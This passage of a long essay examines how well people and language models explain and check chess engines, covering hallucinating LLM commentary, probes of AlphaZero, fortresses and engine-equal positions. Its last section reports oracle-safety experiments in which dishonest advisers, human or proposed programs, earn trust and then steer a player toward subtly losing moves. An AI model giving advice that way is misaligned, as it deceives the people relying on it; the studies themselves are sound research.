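A researcher could test how well commentators understand a position without an engine by asking them who is better, and why, before showing them the engine's evaluation. Seirawan already does roughly this in public. The researcher could compare his reasons with those of commentators who covered the same games with an evaluation bar on the screen.

Showing commentators a false evaluation would be a harsher test. If the evaluation bar favoured Black when White was better, commentators would pass by objecting that the bar looked wrong. If they instead explained Black's supposed advantage as fluently as they would a real one, their reasons would not be coming from the position.

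An engine can also help test the reason itself. Suppose White is better by 1.6 pawns and the commentator blames the weak square on b6. If the commentator is right, moving a black pawn from a6 back to a7, where it guards b6, should reduce White's advantage. If the evaluation hardly changes, b6 was probably not the main problem. A single result wouldn't settle the question, because moving a pawn affects other things too. But if a commentator's reasons kept failing such tests, they wouldn't explain much.

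Harikrishna's question requires no equipment. It is about a natural move that the engine line leaves out, so someone who has only read the line usually can't answer it.

People who have seen an answer also tend to overestimate how easily they would have found it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The spectators who mocked Grischuk and Ding may have had this bias, but we can't tell from their comments how common it is among chess players or whether grandmasters are less prone to it. To measure it, a researcher could split equally strong players into two groups, show one group the engine's move and ask whether they would have found it, and have the other group try to find it. If 70 per cent of the first group said yes and only 20 per cent of the second group found the move, the difference would show how much seeing the answer had inflated the first group's confidence.

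## Tools that try to explain engine moves

An engine gives a score and a line of moves, and the player has to work out why the moves are good. Programmers have been trying to automate that explanation since at least the 1990s, and some of their tools now write fluent paragraphs about why a move is good. These explanations can be wrong about the position, and even a correct one can be unrelated to how the engine chose the move.

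### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation of an engine's move is plausible if it makes sense to someone looking at the board, and faithful if it states what actually caused the engine to choose the move. For example, a tool might explain the pawn move to g6 in the beginner's opening by stating that it blocks the queen's path to f7. This is true and plausible, but moving the queen to e7 also stops the mate, so the explanation doesn't show why the engine preferred the pawn move.

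A student can learn from a true reason for a move even if the engine didn't use it. But someone deciding whether to trust an engine's choice needs a faithful explanation, one that describes how the engine chose, because only that would show in which positions it would choose differently. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) thought faithful explanations might be out of reach for some networks. They wrote that if a network's internal workings have little in common with human concepts, people will struggle to get anything better than "some alternative rationalisation".

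Faithfulness is also harder to check. Anyone can see on the board whether a queen attacks a bishop, but to find out whether the attack affected the engine's choice, a tester would have to remove it and see whether the engine still picks the same move. Some tools highlight the pieces that supposedly count most towards a move instead of explaining it in words. McGrath and colleagues mention a discouraging result about similar methods, which are meant to mark the parts of an input that matter to a network: the highlights looked the same for a trained network and an untrained one.

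### Reasons taken from the search

DecodeChess, an online service dating from 2017, puts engine analysis into sentences. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* mentions it as an example of explaining chess in natural language. Such a tool can draw on the engine's search, including branches that the printed line leaves out.

A program could find the reasons for the pawn move to g6 by running three searches. First, it skips Black's turn, finds that White's queen then gives mate on f7, and reports a threat. Next, it plays the pawn move and finds that the mate is gone and the pawn attacks the queen. Finally, it puts Black's knight back on b8, finds that the pawn move now loses a rook, and reports that the move depends on the knight. Anyone can repeat these searches, and together the results cover most of what a player needs to know about the move.

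It is much harder to explain why the engine preferred the pawn move to the queen move. Suppose the engine scores the position at −0.30 after the pawn move and −0.10 after the queen move (these numbers are invented). Neither move loses anything, and each score comes from a quiet position at the end of a line perhaps a dozen moves long. If the engine used a handwritten evaluation, a tool could compare those two final positions term by term. The comparison might show that king safety accounts for 0.15 of the difference and piece mobility for 0.05. That explanation would be faithful but incomplete, because it would not tell a player why both sides should head for those two positions.

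Stockfish no longer has a handwritten evaluation, so a tool that uses it gets only a number for each of the two final positions. If the tool says the pawn move is better for king safety, that reason must have come from somewhere other than the engine's evaluation.

### Commentary learned from people

In 2018, Harsh Jhamtani and colleagues trained a program to comment on each move of a game, using comments that people had posted on a social forum. A program trained this way learns what people tend to write about similar moves, so if they tend to praise the winner's moves, it will too. What people thought of a move also may not be why an engine would choose it.

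Large language models have learned from far more text and write much better prose, but they have a similar weakness. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) asked six of them to explain 325 moves, each from a given position, as an instructor would to a club player. They then split the commentary into small factual claims, which one of the six, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, checked with chess software. One model wrote that moving the queen to e4 centralised it, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared to enter Black's position along the e-file. The first claim was true, but the queen did not attack the bishop, and a pawn on e5 blocked the file.

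Four of the models also wrote commentary with access to Stockfish and to tools that look up pieces, attacks and legal moves. For 125 of the positions, Hebbar and colleagues had lists of the important ideas, taken from books and online studies by strong players, so they could also count how many of those ideas the models mentioned.

| Model | False claims, without tools | False claims, with tools | Expert ideas covered, without tools | Expert ideas covered, with tools |
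|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% | 58.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% | 30.1% | 53.2% |

Tools reduced false claims for every model, but they didn't reliably help the models find the ideas that matter. Software can confirm that a rook attacks a pawn, but the commentator still has to notice that the pawn decides the game. GPT-5.4 made fewer than half as many errors with tools but covered no more of the experts' points. Gemini's coverage fell only because it used up its tool-call allowance and wrote nothing for 25 of the 125 positions.

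If 9.2 per cent of small claims are wrong and errors are independent, a statement made of five such claims will be entirely right only about 62 per cent of the time. Hebbar and colleagues counted a statement as correct only if all its parts were true and any "because" linking them was correct too. By that standard, GPT-5.4 with tools got 59.4 per cent of its statements right.

Without an engine, the models were also poor at recognising bad moves. Hebbar and colleagues scored them from 0 to 100 on how well they caught mistakes without raising false alarms. GPT-5.4 scored 12.5, mostly arguing that bad moves were good. With tools its score rose to 97.6, which Hebbar and colleagues attributed to the engine's evidence rather than better judgement of chess. Much like a commentator with an evaluation bar, a language model with an engine therefore gets the verdict before it looks for reasons.

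Readers can't rely on the prose to reveal errors. An earlier scoring method, in which a language model grades the commentary, gave 4.9 out of 5 to a text with errors in two of its three main claims. It gave high marks for relevance to 96.9 per cent of the commentaries GPT-5.4 wrote without tools, and to the same percentage of those in which at least half the claims were false.

The new checker makes mistakes too. Four club-level players reviewed 50 of its verdicts on claims, and agreed with 83 to 94 per cent of its rejections but only 14 to 57 per cent of its acceptances. The second range is rough because it covers only 15 verdicts, but it suggests that the models made more errors than the table shows. However, OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.4, so today's error rates may well be lower.

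In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026), training a model specifically on chess commentary substantially reduced the simplest errors, those about tactics and where the pieces stand. The researchers suspect that some kinds of additional training then encourage the model to give longer variations, which are harder to keep correct. Hebbar and colleagues saw something similar in the leading models when they had no tools: they rarely misplaced a piece at the start, but lost track of the position after several moves of a variation.

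### A language model that plays like a grandmaster

If language models don't play chess well enough to explain it, one remedy is to give them a chess player's knowledge. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected Leela Chess Zero's neural network to a small language model and called the combination QUEEN. As it writes, the language model can read the numbers that Leela's network computes for the position.

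They first trained the connection on simple questions whose answers a program could verify, such as which pieces can give check. They then showed the model explanations of up to 15,000 positions, written by GPT-5.6-Sol, to teach it the format. The model then improved on its own explanations over seven rounds. In each round, it named three promising moves in a position and explained the positions that followed. Another language model merged the three explanations into one account of why the best move was better than the others. QUEEN then trained on the merged accounts, except those whose lines Stockfish showed to be worse than the original ones. Reasons therefore passed back from later positions to earlier ones, much as scores do in an ordinary search.

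QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697 on Lichess's blitz scale, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on that site. The estimate comes from only 32 games, but GPT-5.6-Sol, the model QUEEN learned to write from, reached just 2071 in the same test, so QUEEN is clearly much stronger.

QUEEN's explanations are less reliable than its moves. Bhaskar and colleagues tested it on 1,000 positions from human games and counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected win rate by 10 per cent or more. QUEEN's recommended move was not a mistake in 97.1 per cent of positions, but the whole line it gave in support was free of mistakes in only 66.6 per cent. So in about three positions out of ten, QUEEN supported a sound move with a faulty line. A learner who judged the explanation by the quality of the move would often learn something false.

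QUEEN was also weak at describing ideas such as pins, forks and outposts. On a scale from 1 to 5, it scored 2.76 for using such concepts correctly, against 3.61 for GPT-5.6-Sol. GPT-5.6-Sol was also the judge and may have favoured its own style, though it scored Gemini above QUEEN too. Bhaskar and colleagues think invented patterns can survive when explanations are merged and pass into the next round. They filtered the explanations by the quality of the moves, so a false description of a sound line could get through.

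Bhaskar and colleagues considered faithfulness, worrying that QUEEN might simply read off Leela's preferred move and attach an explanation afterwards. To check, they took 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, and QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 538 of them. This shows that QUEEN doesn't just copy Leela, but not that the reasons in the text produced the move, because a model can choose a move for other reasons and then make up the explanation. It also means that QUEEN can't be used to explain Leela's choices, since in more than half of these positions it explained a move that Leela would not have chosen.

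### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

Researchers can look for human concepts inside an engine's network instead of having the engine generate an explanation. McGrath and colleagues, who included Kramnik, did this with AlphaZero. AlphaZero had learned chess without seeing any human games, so any human concepts in its network must have come from the game itself.

They used probes. A probe is a simple formula that tries to predict a human concept from the numbers in one layer of the network. To build one for king safety, the researchers take 100,000 positions from human games and use the handwritten code of an old version of Stockfish to score the safety of the king in each. They also run the positions through AlphaZero's network and record the layer's numbers z₁, z₂ and so on. Then they look for the weights w₁, w₂, … and the constant b that make

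w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

come as close as possible to Stockfish's scores. If the formula also works on 30,000 positions it hasn't seen, the layer must contain information about king safety in an easily readable form.

McGrath and colleagues built such probes for the terms of Stockfish's evaluation and for 116 further concepts, from having both bishops to being able to capture the queen. Many worked at least partly, though they generally predicted little until about 32,000 steps into training, after which they improved quickly. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation from human concepts. Early in training, the value of the pieces predicted it best, and king safety and mobility became important only later, which is similar to the order in which a beginner's priorities change.

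Probes can detect king safety in AlphaZero's network, but that doesn't prove that AlphaZero plays a given move for the sake of king safety. McGrath and colleagues (2022) stress in the journal version that probes show correlation, not causation. A network might encode that a king is exposed without using that information to choose a move. The probes also examined only the network, whereas AlphaZero chooses its moves through a search that uses the network.

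The human concepts don't account for everything in the network either. For many concepts the probes stopped improving about halfway through the network's twenty blocks. The remaining blocks, which are closest to the choice of move, were either selecting moves or computing something not on the researchers' list. During training, AlphaZero's representation of the threats in a position at first became more like Stockfish's, then less like it as the program grew stronger still.

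The probes' worst errors came in twelve positions where the prediction for Stockfish's total score was far too favourable to White. In all twelve, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's static score counts the queen as long as it is on the board, so the error suggests that AlphaZero's network had already taken the queen's loss into account. A human concept and something in the network may therefore share a name without meaning quite the same thing.

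In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found a stronger version of this drift in a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers that make it play so well. The deeper layers may instead encode ideas that people lack, or they may still encode the human ideas in a form that the researchers' methods couldn't read.

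### Looking for ideas that people lack

A probe can only find concepts that somebody has already named. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find unnamed ones. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, because the stronger version's choice probably depended on what it had learned most recently.

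For each position, the researchers compared the line AlphaZero chose with lines it searched but rejected, leaving out pairs it rated about equally. They assumed that a concept is a direction in the network, meaning a set of weights that turns a layer's numbers into a single score. They then looked for a direction that gives the chosen line a higher score than the rejected ones.

Imagine a layer with only four numbers. At some point in the chosen line they are 3, 1, 5 and 2, and at the same point in the rejected line they are 3, 4, 2 and 2. A direction that counts only the third number separates the two, with scores of 5 and 2. Many other directions would also work, so Schut and colleagues took the one with the smallest total weight. If v is the direction and z⁺ and z⁻ are the layer's numbers in the chosen and rejected lines, they minimised

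|v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

while requiring v·z⁺ to exceed v·z⁻ at every step of the line. This tends to set most of the weights to zero, so the resulting direction is called sparse. The real layers they used have 16,384 numbers each. If AlphaZero chose a line because it avoided something, the inequality runs the other way.

Most directions found this way are useless. Some fit only one position, and others represent ideas that every player knows, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters.

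The researchers then tested whether each direction could be taught, using an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. For each direction, they collected other positions in which it separated the chosen line from a rejected one, and picked a student that agreed with the finished AlphaZero's move in fewer than a fifth of them. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Training on a real concept should help the student with positions it hasn't seen, and should help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the directions.

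The filter for novelty compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. The researchers ran both sets of games through the network, extracted the main patterns in each, and tried to rebuild each direction from each set of patterns. They kept a direction only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the directions that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the first filter and 17 or 18 would survive both.

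The second filter does not strictly measure novelty. A pattern may be more common in AlphaZero's games because the program reaches positions that people avoid, even if people would not find the idea strange. Schut and colleagues accept that the concepts may be closely related to familiar ones, but argue that they can still be new in how they apply to particular arrangements of pieces.

The method interested people working on AI safety because it doesn't require anyone to name an idea before looking for it. The LessWrong post *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* links it to the researcher Collin Burns's argument that such methods should still work on systems that surpass people.

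### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first looked for the right continuation in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and lines, and finally worked on new puzzles for the same concepts. No one told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

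| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The percentages come from the 2023 preprint, and the journal version adds the counts. The journal version gives the fourth grandmaster's second score as 7 of 15, but the gain it reports, 6 percentage points, fits 7 of 16. The rows add up to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the teaching and 24 out of 52 after it. All four grandmasters improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before, and the first accounts for five of the eleven additional correct answers.

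Scores improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors from zero, far beyond chance, but that standard error looks too small. With eight concepts up and two down, the ordinary calculation across concepts gives at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would still seldom produce a gain that large, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be if the published standard error were right.

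The puzzles before and after the teaching were necessarily different, and the researchers assigned them at random. With only four puzzles per concept, a hard puzzle in the first set and an easy one in the second would be enough to create a gain. A grandmaster who scored 0 out of 12 had probably also been unlucky, and would probably do better on a second set even without teaching.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. A grandmaster who found an equally good alternative got no credit, and AlphaZero is weaker than today's Stockfish, so its move won't always have been the best one. According to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move but gave the wrong reasons also got no credit. This makes lucky guesses less of a worry, but it means the scores depend partly on someone's judgement of the reasons.

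A bigger gap in the design is that no comparison group of grandmasters studied random AlphaZero positions. The researchers did make this comparison when they taught the concepts to a neural network, and they checked that training on a concept worked better than training on random positions. The four grandmasters who took part may have learned the specific concepts, or they may just have learned from a dozen surprising solutions to look past the move they would normally play.

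In the journal version, Schut and colleagues list this possibility as a confounder. They reply that top players already search for non-obvious ideas routinely, so a reminder should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. This argument is reasonable, but the same players had missed three-quarters of the puzzles the first time. They also call the study a proof of concept, which is a fair description. The puzzles are public, so another team could give them to a larger group and include the missing comparison. However, AlphaZero and the grandmasters' individual answers are not available.

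Anything the grandmasters learned came from examples. They saw positions and engine lines, as players do at home, but a method based on AlphaZero's network had chosen them. The examples came without explanations, so the grandmasters had to supply any reasons themselves. One said that a queen move to d2 "stops Ne4 and protects f4" and would help if White later pushed the b-pawn. This is a good chess explanation, and it may be why AlphaZero played the move, but the grandmaster gave it after seeing AlphaZero's choice.

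In another puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, so that Black would attack it with a pawn move to h6, and only then went back to e3. This detour prepares a queen sacrifice, though it looks like a wasted move. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because the pawn on h6 has weakened the shelter of Black's king. If the pawn were not on h6, White would be lost instead of better. A player can understand that reason, test it on the board and use it in another game.

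Schut and colleagues could explain the bishop move well because it depends on one pawn. They found it much harder to explain what the bishop move and the queen move have in common, although they had found both using the same direction in the network. Their best description is that the concept uses the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often while improving the placement of the pieces. That would describe a large part of good chess, including many moves the grandmasters would have found without help.

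## Whether experts can tell when an engine is wrong

A player who can't explain why an engine prefers a move may still be able to check it, that is, to judge whether the move is right even though they couldn't have found it themselves. Chess players check an engine's verdicts every day, whenever it marks a move they liked as a mistake.

### Trying a reply and reading the answer

To check an engine's claim, a player enters the move they would have preferred and reads the engine's answer. They then look for an improvement, enter that, and repeat until they have nothing left to try.

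Suppose White's king is on g1 behind three unmoved pawns, White's only other piece is a rook on a1, and Black has a rook on d8 with a clear path down the d-file. White wants to take an undefended pawn on a7, but the engine marks the capture as a blunder. The player enters the capture, and Black's rook moves to d1, giving checkmate. White's own pawns and the black rook leave the king no safe square, and White's rook on a7 can neither block the check nor capture the black rook. The player can now tell from the rules of chess that the capture was a blunder, without having to trust the engine.

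Now suppose the engine prefers a knight retreat to an exchange of bishops by 0.30 pawns. The player enters the exchange, and the engine shows ten quiet moves and a slightly worse evaluation. They try a different fourth move and get ten different quiet moves and another evaluation. Neither side loses a piece in any of these lines. The player may reasonably conclude that the retreat is better, since the engine is usually right about such things, but they are still relying on the engine they set out to check.

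Players can check an engine's line only if it ends in a position they can judge. Stronger players can judge more positions, so they can stop earlier. Even a tactical line can run for twenty moves without reaching such a position, as Seirawan found in the queen ending he had to hand over to the engine.

### How a person can judge a fortress

A fortress is a defensive set-up that the other side can't break, even with extra pieces. Fortresses are the clearest cases in which an ordinary player can be right and a top engine wrong.

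Laszlo Hazai built a famous one at a junior tournament in 1970. Playing Black in a bad endgame against Arshak Petrosian, Hazai moved the queen to b6, where a white knight could simply take it. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) gives the moves that followed:

1. Petrosian took the queen, and Black's c-pawn recaptured. Black had only a bishop against a queen, but the two sides' pawns now blocked each other everywhere except on the kingside.
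2. White pushed a pawn to h4, because otherwise Black would have put a pawn there and closed the last gap. Black's g-pawn captured it, which gave Black two pawns on the h-file, on h4 and h5.
3. White's queen set off for h3, from where it could have got in behind Black's pawns. Black pushed the front pawn to h3 first.
4. White's g-pawn took it, since it would otherwise have advanced again. Black then moved the other pawn up to h4, and White's own pawn was stuck on the square the queen needed.

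Petrosian shuffled the king and queen around for six more moves and agreed to a draw.

A player can verify this draw without calculating long variations. The pawns can't move, the queen can't get into Black's position, and White can open the board only by giving up the queen for a pawn, which doesn't work while Black still has the bishop. This rules out every plan White could have, however many moves it takes.

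An ordinary engine search contains no such argument. It looks a limited number of moves ahead, and at the end of every branch White still has a queen against a bishop. The fifty-move rule would make the game a draw, but only a hundred half-moves later. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) reports that the leading programs of the time all took Hazai's queen, as Petrosian had. White could have won by leaving the queen alone and bringing the king and knight round to capture Black's pawn on a5.

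Once the fortress was complete, the engine Rybka put White between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns ahead at every search depth from 2 to 20 half-moves. Guid and Bratko saw that such a flat score could be a warning sign. In a position that is really winning, a deeper search usually finds more progress, so the score rises. In twelve fortresses from an endgame manual, the scores of both programs they tried levelled off. A player can therefore catch some of an engine's errors by letting it run and watching whether a big advantage grows.

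The test also gives false alarms. Guid and Bratko describe another blocked position in which Rybka's score hardly moved, although White can win by sacrificing two of the three remaining pawns. Rybka in its normal mode did not recommend the first sacrifice even at a depth of 30. An earlier version, searching four half-moves or more, gave the same score of 4.92 to every winning position with king and rook against a bare king, one of the first wins beginners learn. So a flat score shows only that the engine hasn't found a way to make progress, and a person still has to look for the breakthrough.

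The physicist Roger Penrose composed a position in 2017 to make a similar point. Black has far more material, but its pieces are jammed together, and White can draw with a king and four pawns. According to ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*, Fritz examined three-quarters of a billion positions and still gave the wrong result.

An engine can misjudge a position and still play it correctly. Datta points out in *CHESS#1244* that an engine defending Penrose's position will find the right moves and draw, even though it evaluates its position as losing. Someone who checked only the engine's moves would find no mistake, but someone who used its evaluation to decide whether to enter the position would be misled.

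### Whether engines still misjudge fortresses

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested engines on several sets of difficult positions, giving Stockfish 20 minutes per move and AlphaZero a comparable search. For the fortresses and Penrose positions, it tested whether the engine's evaluation was accurate.

| Positions | Stockfish 8 | Stockfish 15 | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
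| 53 fortresses and Penrose positions | 32% | 57% | 45% |
| 15 long puzzles that trick engines | 47% | 51% | 30% |
| 200 puzzles collected by computer-chess enthusiasts | 74% | 88% | 66% |

Stockfish 8 had a handwritten evaluation and Stockfish 15 a neural network, but the versions are more than five years apart and differ in many other ways. AlphaZero, which learned its whole evaluation, did worse than Stockfish 15 on all three sets, so learned evaluation evidently isn't enough to fix the problem. The 53 positions also include many variations on the same few ideas, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often engines go wrong in fortresses generally.

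Zahavy and colleagues also studied why AlphaZero fails. A smaller version of the program solved under 4 per cent of the fortress set. After it played training games from those positions, without being shown the solutions, it solved 96 per cent. But when they held back one of Penrose's positions and its variations and trained the program on the rest, it solved only 12 per cent of those it hadn't seen. It had learned particular fortresses rather than the general idea that a blocked position may be a draw, which a person can pick up from one or two examples.

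Stockfish has since reached version 19, which may well do better. According to Stockfish's developers, the networks for version 18 could train on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. Yet a fortress stopped Stockfish from winning a competitive game as recently as April 2025. Playing White against Leela, Stockfish had a strong attack and rated its win as practically certain. Leela gave up its queen on move 47 and closed the remaining ways into its position. Stockfish moved its rooks and queen for more than thirty moves and sacrificed a rook on move 83, but found no way through. The game ended in a draw after 132 moves.

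The Spectator says that humans can readily see what Stockfish could not. This is probably true of the position after the queen sacrifice, but the columnist knew how the game had ended. Seeing on move 47 that the sacrifice would work is much harder. Petrosian didn't foresee the fortress either when Hazai offered his queen.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, uses a blocked position of this kind to argue that Stockfish beats every human even though it doesn't understand every position better than every human. The post also describes a puzzle that its author and a friend had judged to be a draw after a long think. The engine's evaluation was different at first, but it soon changed to a draw as they stepped through its line one move at a time. This is a best case for checking an engine, and it worked because they already had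 a reason to think that the extra material was useless.

One commenter on the post replied that fortresses are rare and that Stockfish's developers have little reason to care about them. The developers accept a change only if the new version does well enough in a long series of test games, and code for detecting fortresses has not added enough strength to justify its complexity. The commenter thought it would be fairly easy to build a slightly weaker Stockfish that recognised fortresses. Most known examples are also compositions. The game against Leela shows that fortresses can arise in ordinary play between engines, but Stockfish won that match anyway, so the commenter is right that this weakness does little harm to its results.

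Other positions that are hard for engines give people no advantage. In a composed endgame known as Plaskett's Puzzle, White can force mate in 30 half-moves. According to *Chess AI* (2021), Stockfish 14 at first rated Black as 2.84 pawns ahead, because the shortcuts that make its search fast had steered it away from the winning branch. It found the mate when given more time. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains computer-generated positions on which Stockfish often needs a long search, probably because the board is so crowded. Unlike in a fortress, a person looking at those positions would have no simple argument against the engine's evaluation.

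### Equal for the engine, unequal for people

Players also disagree with an engine evaluation of 0.00, which means the position is level. A grandmaster may say that Black is much easier to play in such a position, and two recent studies suggest that these judgments are often right.

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimated how hard it would be to follow engine lines in about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship. If the best move is better than the second-best by Δ centipawns, his model gives a player the following probability of choosing it:

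p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

Δ₀, the smallest difference the player can reliably notice, is set at 10 centipawns for experts and 100 for beginners. If the best move is 20 centipawns better at each of eight successive half-moves, an expert has an 88 per cent chance of finding each one and about a 36 per cent chance of finding the whole line. For a beginner, the chances are 55 per cent and less than 1 per cent.

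The model's experts had the most trouble in positions within a pawn of equality, which made up about 64 per cent of the total. But some of this difficulty is harmless, because the model rates a choice between two almost equally good moves as very difficult, even though a player who picks the second-best move loses almost nothing. Barthelemy also calculated difficulty from engine scores and assumed skill levels, and did not measure how well people did.

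Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, studied 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within 10 centipawns of zero and that people had reached some 16 million times in Lichess games in October 2025. For each game, he subtracted the score that the players' ratings predicted for White from White's actual score. If the ratings predict 0.51 and White averages 0.56, the position's skew is +0.05, which is worth about as much as a 50-point rating advantage.

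Most of the skews were small, with a median size of about 0.018, ignoring direction. In 71 positions, the skew was at least 0.05 in the same direction in two separate groups of accounts. These positions included both wild gambits and quiet positions with no visible tactics.

Small differences like these could easily be noise, so Park checked whether the skews in one group of accounts predicted those in the other. He compared positions only within the same opening family, so that the result wouldn't just reflect some openings scoring well. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the skew carries over in full, the result was 0.69, or close to 1 after correction for measurement noise. The October skews also predicted those of June 2026, with a figure of 0.90, so the pattern is clearly real, at least in online play.

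The skewed results don't show that Stockfish misjudged the positions. Leela, a different kind of engine, also rated 1,660 of the 1,661 as roughly equal, and the small differences among Stockfish's own scores accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in skew within opening families. An evaluation of zero means that the game should be drawn if both sides play extremely well. People can still do better with one side, because it may have several safe moves at every turn while the other has to find a single good one. Stockfish does misjudge Hazai's fortress, because White can't win it even with perfect play.

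Park's data can't show that the favoured side really has the easier task. In the positions with large skews, players on the worse side spent about 67 per cent longer on their next move than players on the better side, which suggests difficulty. But players on the better side also moved faster than in comparable neutral positions, so many may have been playing moves they had prepared at home. Park plans a randomised experiment in which players are assigned to both sides of a position. About three-quarters of the data come from blitz games, and very few from slow ones. The skews were only slightly smaller among players rated above 1800 than among those below 1500, but this is weak evidence about grandmasters with two hours to think.

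A player who says "Black is better here" when an engine rates the position as equal should explain what they mean by "better." If they mean that Black would win with best play, the engine is almost certainly the better judge. If they mean that they would rather play Black against a person, they may be right, and the engine's rating doesn't count against them.

### When to disbelieve an engine

Experts used to have a good idea of where engines went wrong. According to LCZero (2018), the website of the Leela project, early programs rarely sacrificed material for an attack, shuffled their pieces at random in closed positions, and were terrible in endgames and fortresses. A grandmaster who disagreed with the engine in a closed position could reasonably trust their own judgement. Deeper searches and more detailed evaluations reduced these weaknesses, and neural networks then removed much of what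 was left.

AlphaZero's games showed how much Stockfish still missed. The 2022 book *Neural Networks for Chess* describes AlphaZero as better at spotting long-term advantages and discusses one of its wins over Stockfish 8, in which the grandmaster Daniel King picked out two decisive positions that Stockfish had misjudged. In both cases, though, a stronger program had exposed the mistake before a human explained it.

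Little direct evidence shows how much more experts trust engines now. The commentators in Anicker's study quickly dropped opinions that the evaluation bar contradicted, but he didn't measure whether they did so more often after 2020. It would be sensible if they did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert notices 80 per cent of an engine's serious errors and wrongly objects to 2 per cent of its correct verdicts. If the engine is wrong in 50 positions out of 1,000, the expert makes 40 justified objections and 19 mistaken ones, so about two in three are right. If a better engine is wrong in only one position out of 1,000, about one objection in 26 is right. The expert still notices the same share of errors, but now has good reason to defer to the engine nearly every time.

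This makes the remaining errors harder to catch, since an expert who has learned to defer to the engine will tend to do so in a fortress too. The best defence is to know where the errors cluster. A player who usually defers, but becomes suspicious when the pawns are locked and a large advantage has stopped growing, will rarely object and will often be right when they do.

### Choosing between honest and dishonest advisers

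Advice meant to make a player lose would be harder to check than Stockfish's mistakes, which aren't designed to fool anyone. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposed studying this with chess programs that give good or deliberately bad advice. A program giving bad advice can't recommend obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening. It has to steer the game towards positions where a losing move looks good and fails only several moves later, which requires knowledge of both chess and how people judge positions.

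In 2023, a small group on LessWrong tried a version with human advisers. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which a player called Alex faced a computer with advice from three stronger players. One adviser was honest and the other two were trying to make Alex lose, but Alex wasn't told which was which. The participants' strength ranged from roughly 800–900 to 1500–1600 on the US rating scale, and Zane estimated the computer's at 1200–1300. Alex and the advisers discussed the moves in an online chat for about two and a half hours.

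Alex won, but was 70 per cent confident that the wrong adviser was the honest one. According to *Deception Chess*, Alex had concentrated on judging the moves instead of the advisers, and had found it much easier to compare the suggestions than to think of a good move unaided.

Other parts of the game are less reassuring. On move 17, one of the dishonest advisers suggested a pawn push that was White's first big mistake, and the honest adviser didn't see what was wrong with it. On move 21, the honest adviser argued for an active queen move. A dishonest one objected that the queen might get trapped, which he believed to be false, and Alex chose a quieter move. Engine analysis later showed that the queen could have been trapped, so the lie saved Alex from a serious mistake. Near the end, the honest adviser recommended a pawn sacrifice that would have won easily, but everyone was too suspicious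 to play it.

The dishonest advisers also gave mostly good advice in the first half of the game to gain Alex's trust. One had planned to betray that trust later, but the computer played so badly that he never got the chance. The win is therefore weak evidence of how well Alex could have resisted determined sabotage.

The skill gap was wider in the second game, where the player was new to chess and the advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. Short of time, the player took a rook on a dishonest adviser's suggestion, although the honest adviser insisted that it was a horrible blunder. He lost his queen as a result and was soon checkmated. Afterwards he said he had been sure that the dishonest adviser was lying. The player in the first game had trusted the wrong adviser and still won.

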